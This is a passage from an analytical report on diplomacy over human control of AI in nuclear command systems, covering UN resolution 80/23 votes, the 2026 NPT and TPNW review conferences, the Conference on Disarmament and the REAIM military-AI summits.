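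Mexico changed the text during the consultations, but earlier versions do not seem to be public, so what is known about the changes comes from delegates' remarks in UN Transcripts. Switzerland praised Mexico for giving the draft a sharper focus and a better balance to attract more support. Japan also valued the revisions, but Egypt regretted that the text had become much less ambitious on disarmament and risk reduction. Some of the final wording looks like the result of these concessions, such as the request that governments report on their policies "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security". The title also refers cautiously to "possible risks", and both Egypt and Zimbabwe complained that the risks were real.

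In the preamble, which gives the reasons for the resolution, the Assembly tries to satisfy supporters of both abolition and risk reduction. It calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use and says that reducing risk is no substitute. It also says that AI could distort decisions and shorten the time for a response, and that technical flaws could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. It takes note of the US–China affirmation of 2024 and of the British and French policy on human control. The United States also follows the British and French policy, but the preamble doesn't mention this.

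In a preamble paragraph on the benefits of AI, the Assembly says that AI could help verify disarmament and make it more transparent, and that AI applications related to nuclear weapons should help reduce risk. The paragraph does not mention better early warning or fewer false alarms, the benefits that armed forces would be most likely to cite.

### The four operative paragraphs

In the first numbered paragraph, the Assembly "demands" that human control and oversight be maintained over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until the weapons are eliminated. The demand covers older automation as well as AI, so it would apply to a system like Russia's Perimeter. Because it names no country, it extends to India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, and arguably to an ally that runs a warning radar for a nuclear-armed partner.

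The Assembly did not define control or oversight, or say where a command system begins. If the system includes early-warning satellites, people would have to oversee the software that filters their data, but the demand would not cover that software if the system begins only when a president joins the conference. Requiring control over a system is also looser than requiring approval of each action. A government could claim to comply if a program rated warnings by itself while an officer supervised it and could switch it off.

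The second paragraph is about doctrine. The Assembly urges "nuclear-weapon States that have not yet done so" to adopt and publish policies that affirm human control and put it into practice. The policies should also rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. This is the most useful request in the resolution, because a government has to do more than repeat a principle if it is to explain how it applies one. UN members left several ways around it, however:

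- Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are not "nuclear-weapon States" under the NPT, so they could say that the request was not addressed to them. India could too, although it calls itself a nuclear-weapon state.
- Britain, France and the United States could reply that they had already published such a policy.
- A program that recommended a launch to a president would not have initiated a decision autonomously, even if the president had no other source of information.
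- The paragraph sets no deadline, and it does not specify which forums governments should inform.

In the third paragraph, the Assembly stresses an urgent need for "common understandings", confidence-building measures and other steps to keep people in control. Confidence-building measures are practical arrangements that make a rival's conduct easier to predict, such as hotlines or advance notice of exercises. Existing disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums are supposed to develop them within their present mandates. But the Assembly did not put any of them in charge, set a timetable or ask the secretary-general for a report. Switzerland voted for the resolution but said it did not explain concretely enough how the follow-up should proceed. The Assembly's wider resolution on military AI, adopted the same day, did schedule informal exchanges in Geneva.

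The fourth paragraph put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next annual session, the 81st, under the heading of general and complete disarmament. This guaranteed a chance to discuss it, but not a new resolution.

"Demands" is stronger than "urges" or "calls upon", but it does not make the resolution binding. Only the fourth paragraph was sure to have an effect, because the Assembly controls its own agenda.

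### How states voted

The First Committee voted on 31 October 2025. Delegations had asked for separate votes on the preamble's paragraph about AI's technical flaws and on whether to take up the item again in 2026. The table below shows how the nuclear-armed and umbrella states voted in committee. The totals give votes for, against and abstentions.

| | Technical flaws of AI | Return of the item in 2026 | Whole draft |
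|---|---|---|---|
| France, Israel, Russia, UK, US | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| China, India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | For | Abstained | Abstained |
| Australia | For | For | For |
| Belgium, Canada, Japan | Abstained | For | Abstained |
| South Korea | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| The other 27 non-nuclear NATO members | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
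| All states | 94–8–47 | 101–7–43 | 115–8–44 |

Of these 32 umbrella states, 31 abstained on the whole draft and only Australia supported it. EU members split by NATO membership. France voted against, the other 22 EU members in NATO abstained, and the four outside the alliance (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) voted in favour. Belarus, where Russia says it has stationed nuclear weapons, also abstained. So did Fiji and Mongolia, even though both belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW).

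Belgium, Canada and Japan declined to endorse the text but voted to discuss the subject again, while most of their allies abstained on that vote too. South Korea took a harder line than any other umbrella state by voting against the paragraph on technical flaws, although it has hosted international talks on military AI.

In the final vote on 1 December, nine states voted against the draft: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but the Central African Republic had also opposed it in committee. Three more states voted in favour than in committee. The United Nations account of the meeting does not name the 44 states that abstained, but the same number abstained in committee, so they were probably mostly the same states.

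Other votes help to explain the abstentions. On the same day as the committee's AI vote, all 29 non-nuclear NATO members voted against a broader resolution on speeding up nuclear disarmament, introduced by Egypt for a group of non-nuclear states. France objected that the text blamed extended deterrence for hastening nuclear decisions. Mexico's AI draft did not criticise alliances, which made it easier for the allies to abstain. The final vote on it was 118 to 9, compared with 119 to 45 for the annual resolution promoting the TPNW. Focusing on controlling nuclear weapons rather than banning them therefore greatly reduced opposition but did little to increase support.

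### Why Britain and France opposed a text that cites their policy

France explained the vote for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025), the statement covered nine drafts, and only two sentences were about AI. In them, France complained that the AI draft neglected the technology's benefits, and renewed the three countries' pledge of human control in almost the same words as the preamble they had just voted against.

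The complaint has some basis, since the benefits mentioned in the preamble are mostly for disarmament. But Australia made the same criticism and voted in favour, and Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. The lack of a passage on benefits therefore seems a weak reason to vote against the text.

Other differences, which France did not mention, may have mattered more. The three governments' own pledge covers only the actions they consider critical, whereas the Assembly's demand covers whole command systems. The three countries also voted against bringing the item back for a second year of debate on their command systems. The United States told the committee on 3 November that it would prefer the recurring nuclear resolutions to come up only every two or three years.

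Unlike Australia, a nuclear-armed government that voted yes would also have accepted a demand addressed to itself, and other states could have quoted its vote whenever they thought it was not complying. Even so, opposing the resolution was awkward for the three governments because it let critics say they rejected human control, which they had just reaffirmed.

### The other explanations

Russia argued that the draft was premature because governments do not agree on what AI is or what human control means, so any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations. Governments do disagree on these terms, but that doesn't make the resolution premature, since its third paragraph calls for work on common understandings of them. Russia's deeper objection was to who would take part, since it wanted mainly nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject.

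China said that the draft's principles and its aim of reducing nuclear risk contained "commendable elements". It abstained because it thought that some paragraphs exaggerated the dangers of military AI and touched on sensitive matters such as nuclear command without properly addressing the concerns of nuclear-weapon States. Mexico could tone down the description of the dangers in a later draft, but it could hardly remove nuclear command, which is the subject of the resolution.

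Pakistan made almost the opposite criticism. It did not mention the AI draft when it explained its position on other texts on 30 October, but after the vote the next day its delegate said that the resolution covered too little, because AI-enabled decision support and autonomous weapons could also cause escalation in regions with nuclear weapons. This is a strong point, because a standard limited to nuclear command would not cover a conventional strike such as the one on the Nur Khan air base earlier that year. Pakistan added that the resolution did not account for how differently nuclear-armed states treat sensitive information about their command systems.

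In the same statement, Pakistan said that decisions to use nuclear weapons "should only be taken by humans". With Pakistan, six of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed that principle, although Pakistan expressed it as a belief and did not describe any rule for its own forces. Its delegate also said that Pakistan had voted in favour of bringing the item back, but the official record lists it as abstaining, and the discrepancy is unexplained.

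India, like Russia, pointed to the lack of agreed concepts, but it abstained instead of voting against. North Korea and Israel explained their votes on other nuclear texts but didn't mention this one. It is also hard to find out why Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted as they did. Argentina was the only country to join Israel and the United States in voting against a resolution about a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, so its vote on AI may reflect its general alignment with Washington.

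Supporters also had reservations. Switzerland abstained on the paragraph about technical flaws because the text seemed to confuse weaknesses of all digital systems, such as vulnerability to hacking, with those specific to AI, such as some models' tendency to invent facts. Switzerland also thought the paragraph might overstate the risk by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Zimbabwe said its vote did not permit any use of nuclear weapons. It wanted nuclear-weapon States to answer for their conduct at the NPT's review conferences. Iran welcomed the resolution as a step towards openness about nuclear arsenals, but hoped a later version would include more of its proposals.

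### The 81st session

The 81st session opened in September 2026, and the item was due for discussion that autumn. No public record can be found of a new draft, its sponsors, amendments or a vote between October and December. Mexico may have introduced a new resolution, settled for a debate or postponed the matter. In 2025 the UN issued the committee's detailed voting record within three weeks of the vote, so a vote in October or November 2026 would normally have left some trace by the end of December. However, UN documents sometimes appear late, so the missing record is only weak evidence that no vote took place.

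India repeated its position on human decisions to the First Committee in October 2026, and a Mexican diplomat spoke about AI and nuclear risk at a forum in New York the next month. But no nuclear-armed state is known to have published a new doctrine in response to the resolution. The NPT review conference of 2026, the first major treaty meeting after the resolution, failed to address AI.

The explanations of vote suggest what a new draft might change. The paragraph on technical flaws received the least support, with 94 votes. Mexico could narrow it to faults specific to AI. It could also acknowledge that AI might help detect false alarms, which would address a criticism that Australia, France, India, Japan and Switzerland all made in some form. These two changes might be enough to win over Belgium, Canada and Japan, which had already voted to continue the discussion. Adding a paragraph on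 conventional systems that could provoke nuclear use would address Pakistan's concern, but it would affect many more armed forces and might lose votes elsewhere.

Every concession also risks displeasing supporters. Egypt already thought that Mexico had given up too much without winning over a single nuclear-weapon State. If a weaker text again failed to win any of them over, Mexico would have given up some of the substance for only a few more votes from those States' allies.

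### A platform for dialogue, or a text without the states it addresses?

Critics can fairly say that the governments the Assembly addressed did not accept its demand. The resolution's second paragraph directly addresses the five nuclear-weapon States, of which four voted against and China abstained in committee. Most supporters have no part in any nuclear command system. Australia, which helps run the base at Pine Gap, is the clearest exception.

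The vote also limits the resolution's legal influence. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered a long series of Assembly resolutions that had declared the use of these weapons illegal. The court said that such resolutions can help show that a rule of customary law exists, but that these fell short of proving that states accepted the rule as law, because they had passed with many votes against and many abstentions. A court would probably treat resolution 80/23 the same way, especially since its opponents include the states whose conduct matters most.

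Supporters of the resolution can answer that governments objected much more to its text than to the principle of human control. No nuclear-armed state told the committee that a machine should be allowed to decide on nuclear use. Russia, the most critical of them, objected to the timing, the terms and the forum. What nuclear-armed governments have said about human control is therefore better evidence of an emerging legal rule than the resolution is. That evidence is still incomplete, because most of those governments presented human control as their policy and none described it as a legal duty.

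Statements made around the vote are part of the case for the resolution as a platform for dialogue. Between 31 October and 3 November 2025, the three Western nuclear powers renewed their pledge, and India and Pakistan, while explaining their abstentions, each stated that people should make the decision. A resolution that returned every year would give other governments a regular occasion to ask for such explanations and to notice changes in wording. For instance, they could ask Pakistan which of its rules put its belief into practice, or France which actions it considers critical.

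This only works if the item regularly returns to the Assembly's agenda. A single debate produced short, general statements, and the Assembly has no procedure for following them up between sessions. Governments could have repeated the same sentences in 2026 without consequence. The platform would be more useful if supporters used it to send the same few written questions to every nuclear-armed state, for example whether software may assign the confidence level of a warning and who must approve a change to that software. A refusal to answer would also be informative, although a government could have legitimate reasons for secrecy.

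## Can the nuclear treaties carry a standard on AI?

No nuclear treaty yet contains a rule on AI. In December 2026 the members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) called for human control, but no nuclear-armed state belongs to that treaty. Five belong to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose review conference considered similar wording in May 2026 but dropped it. The conference then failed to agree on a final document because of a dispute over Iran.

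### How the NPT review process works

The 191 parties to the NPT meet about every five years, usually for four weeks, to review how governments have carried out the treaty and to agree on next steps. A preparatory committee meets in the years before each conference. If the conference produces a final document, the parties adopt it by consensus, which means that no party objects.

The rules of procedure allow a vote by two-thirds majority once every effort at consensus has failed. No review conference has adopted a final document that way, so in practice each of the 191 parties has a veto. The nuclear-weapon States could easily ignore a disarmament text adopted over their objections, and any government might be outvoted on a later text.

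Only four of the eleven NPT review conferences, those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, agreed on a full final document. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, attributes the success of 1975 partly to cooperation between the superpowers, and the failure of 1980 to the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and that Russia did so in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it occupies. The 2026 conference also failed, the first time that three in a row had ended without agreement (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*).

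The veto has most of its effect during drafting. When a conference president hears that a government cannot accept a sentence, the president will often delete the sentence to save the rest of the document, so the government doesn't have to block anything in public.

Amending the NPT would be harder still. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon States and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and it binds only the states that ratify it. An AI standard under the NPT would therefore almost certainly be a paragraph in a final document. That paragraph would be a political commitment, although lawyers could use it to interpret the treaty.

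### NPT commitments that could support a rule

In the treaty's preamble, the parties recognise the need "to make every effort to avert the danger" of nuclear war. Article VI obliges them to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. An agreement to limit AI that tracks submarines or mobile launchers could count as a measure against an arms race. A promise to keep people in control of launch decisions fits Article VI less well, because it would leave every weapon in place.

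Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon States from transferring control over nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". Few governments would accept that the article also covers software, because the drafters were thinking of other countries and groups.

The best basis for a standard on AI is probably the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2010 action plan, the last one the parties agreed on. Under Action 5, the nuclear-weapon States undertook to reduce the risk of accidental use, consider other states' interest in lowering the readiness of nuclear forces, and become more transparent. Supporters of a standard could present independent confirmation of warnings, or rigorous testing of warning software, as a way to meet the existing commitment on accidental use, without asking for a new principle.

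The plan also calls for governments to report on what they have done, which could give others a chance to ask about AI. One working paper for the 2026 conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), called on the nuclear-weapon States to report to the preparatory committee in 2028 on their disarmament steps.

But old commitments offer limited protection. In *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that in 2026 the nuclear-weapon States refused to reaffirm their "unequivocal undertaking" of 2000 to eliminate their arsenals. The draft only recalled the undertaking, with a qualification.

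### AI in the 2026 drafts

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had brought their pledge on human control to the 2022 conference in a joint working paper, but the preparatory meetings that followed did not turn it into agreed language. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) reports that Russia insisted on a footnote stating that the chair's summary of the 2024 session was not a consensus document. At the last session, in May 2025, the parties came close to agreeing on a better review process. Kimball's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (2025) attributes the failure to disputes among them.

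The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to leave more time for bargaining. He released a first draft on 6 May, in the second week, whereas the 2022 conference had no comparable text until its final week (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*). Viet called his draft "Draft Zero" and revised it four times.

Draft Zero already called for human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that many states supported this, but several wanted the text to require human control specifically over decisions on nuclear use, and several thought it did too little about AI in command systems. The table shows how the wording changed.

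| Draft | Human control | AI and other new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Zero, 6 May | Over nuclear weapons "at all times" | Measures to reduce risks, including entanglement and interference with command and control |
| Revision 1, 13 May | Human control and involvement "over decisions to employ nuclear weapons"; welcomes existing pledges | Names AI; keeps entanglement |
| Revision 2, 17 May | As in Revision 1, but "full and effective" | Names AI; drops entanglement; adds the benefits of technology |
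| Revision 3, 21 May | None | "Discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Revision 4, 22 May | None | As in Revision 3 |

The entries for Revisions 1 and 2 call for some caution because they come mainly from *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an anonymous online comparison of Draft Zero with Revision 1, and from its continuation, which covers Revision 2. Both carry a warning that they are unverified, but they agree with better sources where they overlap. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) quotes the same phrases from Draft Zero, and Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, quotes the same call for "full and effective" human control from Revision 2.

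If the comparison is accurate, the text had become much narrower before the president deleted it. From Revision 1 onwards, it covered decisions to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings and options that inform them, much like the US–China affirmation of 2024. Revision 2 also removed the mention of entanglement, the main link between nuclear risk and conventional military AI. The new reference to benefits may have been meant for governments that had criticised the General Assembly's resolution for neglecting those benefits.

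The deletion of procedures to give leaders more time to decide was less noticed but may have mattered as much. According to the same comparison, the first three drafts suggested such procedures, which would help against false alarms whether or not AI caused them. Elbahtimy confirms that Revision 2 listed detailed measures, including the "lowest feasible levels of alert". In Revision 3, the nuclear-weapon States only had to "explore voluntary measures".

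### Who objected?

Published accounts name only Russia as an opponent of the wording on human control. Sethi and Samudra report that Russia called the reference unnecessary, and InDepthNews (2026) says that Russia alone opposed the language on AI. Neither quotes the Russian delegation, but the objection is consistent with Russia's view that the subject is mainly for nuclear-armed states to discuss.

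Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026) reports that some parties had the plenary closed to observers, and its account of the debate stops at paragraph 14 of the draft. In the comparison, human control appears in paragraph 59 of Revision 2, so governments probably argued about it in private. Other delegations may also have objected.

The supporters included the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea, according to Sethi and Samudra. Cambodia said that no one could delegate the decision to an automated system. South Korea joined the supporters even though, six months earlier, it had abstained on the General Assembly's resolution and voted against the paragraph on AI's technical flaws. An umbrella state that finds a detailed text unacceptable may still support a short sentence on human control.

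Sethi and Samudra blame the nuclear-armed states as a group, and suggest that they want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made a stronger promise, and China had accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons itself. But the five did work together to remove specific commitments from the document, according to Flatoff and Kimball. Passages on no first use, a successor to New START and a halt to producing fissile material also disappeared. None of the four states with a pledge on human control is known to have fought to keep the sentence.

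Determined supporters sometimes saved a passage. The United States tried to remove language supporting the nuclear test ban treaty, and Flatoff and Kimball credit the large majority that supports the treaty with keeping that language in the final draft. That majority could point to earlier NPT documents that endorsed the test ban. Supporters of human control had no earlier consensus text to cite, and it is unclear how many of them would have risked the whole document for a passage on it.

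### Why the conference failed

AI was not a known cause of the failure. By the final day, the draft contained nothing on AI that a nuclear-weapon State was likely to reject. The only paragraph still in brackets, which mark text the parties have not agreed, said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the document no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet said more than one section had caused difficulties, but he called the Iran paragraph "a very important reason" for the impasse. He never put the text to a decision, so officially no state blocked it.

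The conference did not adopt the final draft, even though the language on human control had been deleted. Adopting it would have given governments a reference to discussing emerging technologies, but no duty to keep people in control.

They would also have gained a better way to ask questions. Revision 3 would have given each nuclear-weapon State a session on its national report at future review conferences, and the UN disarmament office would have collected questions from other parties in advance. Elbahtimy considers this the most concrete part of the draft. A government could have asked, for example, whether software may assign the confidence level of a missile warning. On the last day, the United States, supported by Japan, proposed adopting the section on the review process separately. Russia and China opposed this, according to the United Nations account. Chatham House's *Global cooperation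 on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also lists Iran as an opponent.

The next preparatory meeting is in 2028 and the next review conference is in 2031. Supporters can make a joint statement without waiting for consensus. At the 2026 conference, 116 parties joined a statement on disarmament education. A similar statement on human control would not be binding, but Russia could not delete it, and umbrella states could join without accepting the rest of a disarmament programme.

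### The first TPNW review conference

The TPNW's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. By the Associated Press count, 75 parties, 26 signatories and 46 observers attended, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states did.

The day before the conference opened, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto told a campaigners' forum that AI could feed bias and disinformation directly into military responses, Karim reported. The conference's declaration called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. It also warned that AI and other new technologies could "elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons" if armed forces used them in nuclear command or "early warning systems". The demand and the warning are both reported in *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press story in The Straits Times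 that quotes the warning but paraphrases the demand.

The TPNW's members went further than the NPT drafts by naming early warning. The drafts mentioned command and control but not warning systems. If the members' demand for human control also covers early warning, a government would have to keep people in charge of assessing an alarm as well as ordering a launch. But the declaration is only a political appeal to countries outside the treaty.

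Members could go further and amend the treaty by a two-thirds majority, but an amendment on AI would have almost no launch decisions to regulate, because a nuclear-armed state that joined would have to take its weapons off operational status immediately and then destroy them.

The treaty's ban on assistance is more promising. Members are forbidden to help anyone possess or use nuclear weapons, though the treaty does not define assistance in detail. They could agree that assistance includes supplying AI models, training data or computing services for a nuclear command system. Such a rule would matter for a country such as Ireland, a TPNW member where large American technology companies run data centres. The rule would be difficult to enforce, since a company may not know what a foreign military customer does with a general-purpose service. But members would be regulating activity on their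 own territory, so they would not need permission from a nuclear-armed state.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Nuclear-armed states taking part | How states agree on a text | Whom it could bind | Result on AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT review conference | China, France, Russia, UK, US | By consensus in practice | All parties, politically | Wording dropped |
| TPNW | None | By consensus if possible, otherwise by two-thirds vote | Members only | Declaration calling for human control |
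| Conference on Disarmament | All nine | By consensus, even on its work programme | States that join a resulting treaty | No negotiations |
| Protocols to regional zones | Up to five | Zone members negotiate with the nuclear-weapon States | States that ratify | None known |

The NPT includes governments that can change a nuclear command system, but they can remove any request made of them. The TPNW's members can ask for what they want because the governments they are addressing don't take part. The NPT is the better route to a text that nuclear-armed states might follow, even though it has produced less. But its membership is also too narrow, because India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

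The two treaties can still affect each other. If TPNW members repeat the early-warning demand at every meeting, it may become familiar text that their diplomats can bring to the NPT preparatory meeting in 2028. But its link to the TPNW could also hurt the demand, since some umbrella states avoid language that seems to endorse the ban. South Korea accepted human control as a separate idea, but it might not accept a sentence copied from a declaration that calls ending reliance on nuclear weapons "imperative".

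### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament is a 65-member body in Geneva that negotiates arms treaties. All nine nuclear-armed states are members, as are Austria, Brazil, Japan and Mexico, so it has the right participants for an AI standard. But it needs consensus on nearly everything, including its annual programme of work, so a single government can prevent talks from starting.

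The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva last negotiated a treaty in 1996, the ban on nuclear tests, and India blocked the result. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. This got around India's veto, but the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, so any one of them can block it. Nine of them have not ratified it, although 178 states have. Drafters of an AI treaty would also have to choose between requiring nuclear-armed states to join, which would let those states delay it, and going ahead without them.

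Governments have also urged the conference since the 1990s to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. Japan's 2025 General Assembly resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), called on it to begin "immediately". There is little reason to expect the conference to work faster on AI, which is newer and harder to define. It is still a useful place to make statements, and India's foreign secretary repeated his country's promise on human decisions there in February 2026.

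The same collection shows how a technical body can avoid the veto. The UN's new expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament will have 21 members who serve in a personal capacity. They should seek consensus on their report, but any expert who disagrees may add a separate view. The General Assembly could create a similar group to study how to test warning software or confirm human control. No single government could suppress the group's findings, but nuclear-armed states could withhold the information it needed.

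### Regional nuclear-weapon-free zones

Five treaties keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Each has a protocol in which the nuclear-weapon States promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. In principle, a new protocol could add a legally binding promise that people would control nuclear decisions.

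The record of existing protocols is discouraging. All five nuclear-weapon States have ratified the Latin American one. The United States signed those for the South Pacific and Africa in 1996 and the one for Central Asia in 2014, but as of 2025 it had ratified none of them. None of the five had signed the Southeast Asian protocol by then, although China had said it was ready to. A new protocol on AI would probably meet similar delays. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have no part in the existing protocols.

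A regional treaty is also a poor fit for this subject. A false alarm about missiles heading for the United States could lead to a launch against Russia, and neither country is in a nuclear-weapon-free zone. A promise to Brazil or Kazakhstan about human control would mean something only if it covered the whole command system, and there is little reason to make such a promise region by region.

A zone's members have more power over what they host. Australia belongs to the South Pacific zone, whose treaty bans stationing nuclear weapons but not warning or communications bases such as Pine Gap. Members could set conditions for AI at such sites, for instance by requiring a person to check any warning before it leaves the base. Any change to the treaty needs every member's agreement, so Australia could block one. It could also negotiate those conditions directly with the United States.

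## What can the talks on military AI contribute?

General talks on military AI have drawn in governments that avoid nuclear disarmament texts, but by December 2026 they had produced no lasting commitment on nuclear decisions. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, about sixty states accepted a sentence on human control over nuclear use, but the next summit's document left it out. Separate talks on autonomous weapons are moving slowly towards rules that would hardly affect the software that informs nuclear launch decisions. The most useful results so far concern testing, record-keeping and decision support, which matter for warning systems even when the texts don't mention nuclear weapons.

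### Three summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are the main forum on military AI outside the UN. Companies, universities and charities take part alongside governments. Each summit has produced a document that governments may endorse but that is not legally binding. The table draws mainly on *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two researchers at RSIS, a Singapore institute, and on the list of endorsing states in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's foreign ministry.

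| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Netherlands, with South Korea | South Korea, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK | Spain |
| Document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Endorsing states | More than 50 | About 60 | 35 on the day, 45 by July 2026 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
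| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Human control over nuclear use | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |

The figure of 35 comes from *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report in Dawn that also implies China rejected the Hague text. The report seems to mix up the first two summits, because it describes both as producing a "blueprint for action", the title of only the Seoul document.

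In paragraph 5 of the Blueprint, the REAIM governments called it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment", and added that this did not prejudice the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Except for that addition, the wording is almost the same as in the 2022 working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The wording covers actions beyond the launch decision, but only those that a government considers "critical". AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) shortened the quotation and left out that qualification, which made the promise sound broader than it was.

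The Netherlands and South Korea accepted this sentence a year before they abstained on General Assembly resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command. A summit on military AI seems to have given them a way to support human control over nuclear decisions without joining a disarmament campaign. An earlier commentary, RSIS (2025), named the sentence as one of three points in the Blueprint that could help develop norms on military AI.

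China attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse the Blueprint. Two months later, China and the United States affirmed the need for human control, but only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may therefore have found the Seoul wording too broad, though it could also have objected to other parts of the document.

### What survived at A Coruña

The third summit was due in the second half of 2025 but took place on 4 and 5 February 2026, with 85 states attending. None of the 28 paragraphs in the Pathways to Action, as published by REAIM (2026), mentions nuclear weapons. One does name artificial superintelligence among the advances that might outpace methods for checking that AI is safe.

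At A Coruña, governments said it was time to put the principles of the 2023 and 2024 documents into practice, so others can argue that the Seoul sentence still applies to the states that accepted it. But a state that endorsed only the 2026 text has promised nothing specific about nuclear weapons.

RSIS attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states, which would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. It is easy to see why they would resist the legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use that REAIM's own expert commission had recommended. It is less clear why the milder Seoul sentence was left out, because the only nuclear-armed states on the Spanish foreign ministry's list, France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, had already said publicly that people should make nuclear decisions. The organisers may have hoped to win over the United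 States or China, or may have thought that resolution 80/23 had given the subject its own place at the UN.

Twenty-five of the 45 endorsing states rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. Brazil, Kazakhstan and Mexico have not endorsed the document, and only four of the sixteen sponsors of the draft that became resolution 80/23 have (Austria, Chile, Ireland and Malta). Because most of the governments with the greatest concern about nuclear AI had not endorsed the document, fewer states had a strong reason to defend the nuclear sentence.

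Several recommendations that survived are still relevant to a missile warning centre. The governments agreed that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The appropriate degree of human involvement depends on the function, the risks and human factors such as training and fatigue. REAIM also recommends testing each system for defined uses, keeping audit trails, creating ways to report incidents and considering crisis-communication arrangements between states.

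These practices resemble the testing and incident-reporting duties that specialists have proposed for nuclear systems, and the document does not exempt nuclear command. Other governments could therefore ask France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom whether they follow these practices in their nuclear warning and command systems. The three could decline to answer, because the document calls for sharing information only "where consistent with national security".

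### The American declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit in February 2023. Its first version contained a sentence on human control over nuclear use that was nearly identical to the one governments later adopted in Seoul. The version that the United States published in November 2023, which other governments endorsed, omitted the sentence partly because officials from some non-nuclear states feared that it would legitimise nuclear use.

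The Seoul text addressed that objection by referring to a world without nuclear weapons. A similar reference might have saved the sentence in 2023, unless other governments had different objections they did not make public.

The declaration's ten remaining measures cover matters such as legal reviews, training, testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. One is that senior officials should oversee uses of military AI that could have serious consequences. It would be hard to exclude nuclear warning from this category, but the declaration does not define it. South Korean officials said the Seoul document covered many of the same subjects, ThePrint reported.

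By late November 2024, the State Department listed 58 states as endorsing the declaration, including France and the United Kingdom but not China, India or Russia. Its status since then is uncertain. The Trump administration is not known to have withdrawn it or convened the endorsing states since taking office. In November 2025 the administration told the First Committee that it welcomed engagement on military AI outside the UN. The declaration would be an obvious basis for that engagement, since the United States wrote it and it creates no legal duties.

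### The General Assembly's resolutions on military AI

In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 that December by 159 votes to 2, with the United States in favour and Russia against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI. It also asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, especially on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, which put decision support on the UN's agenda.

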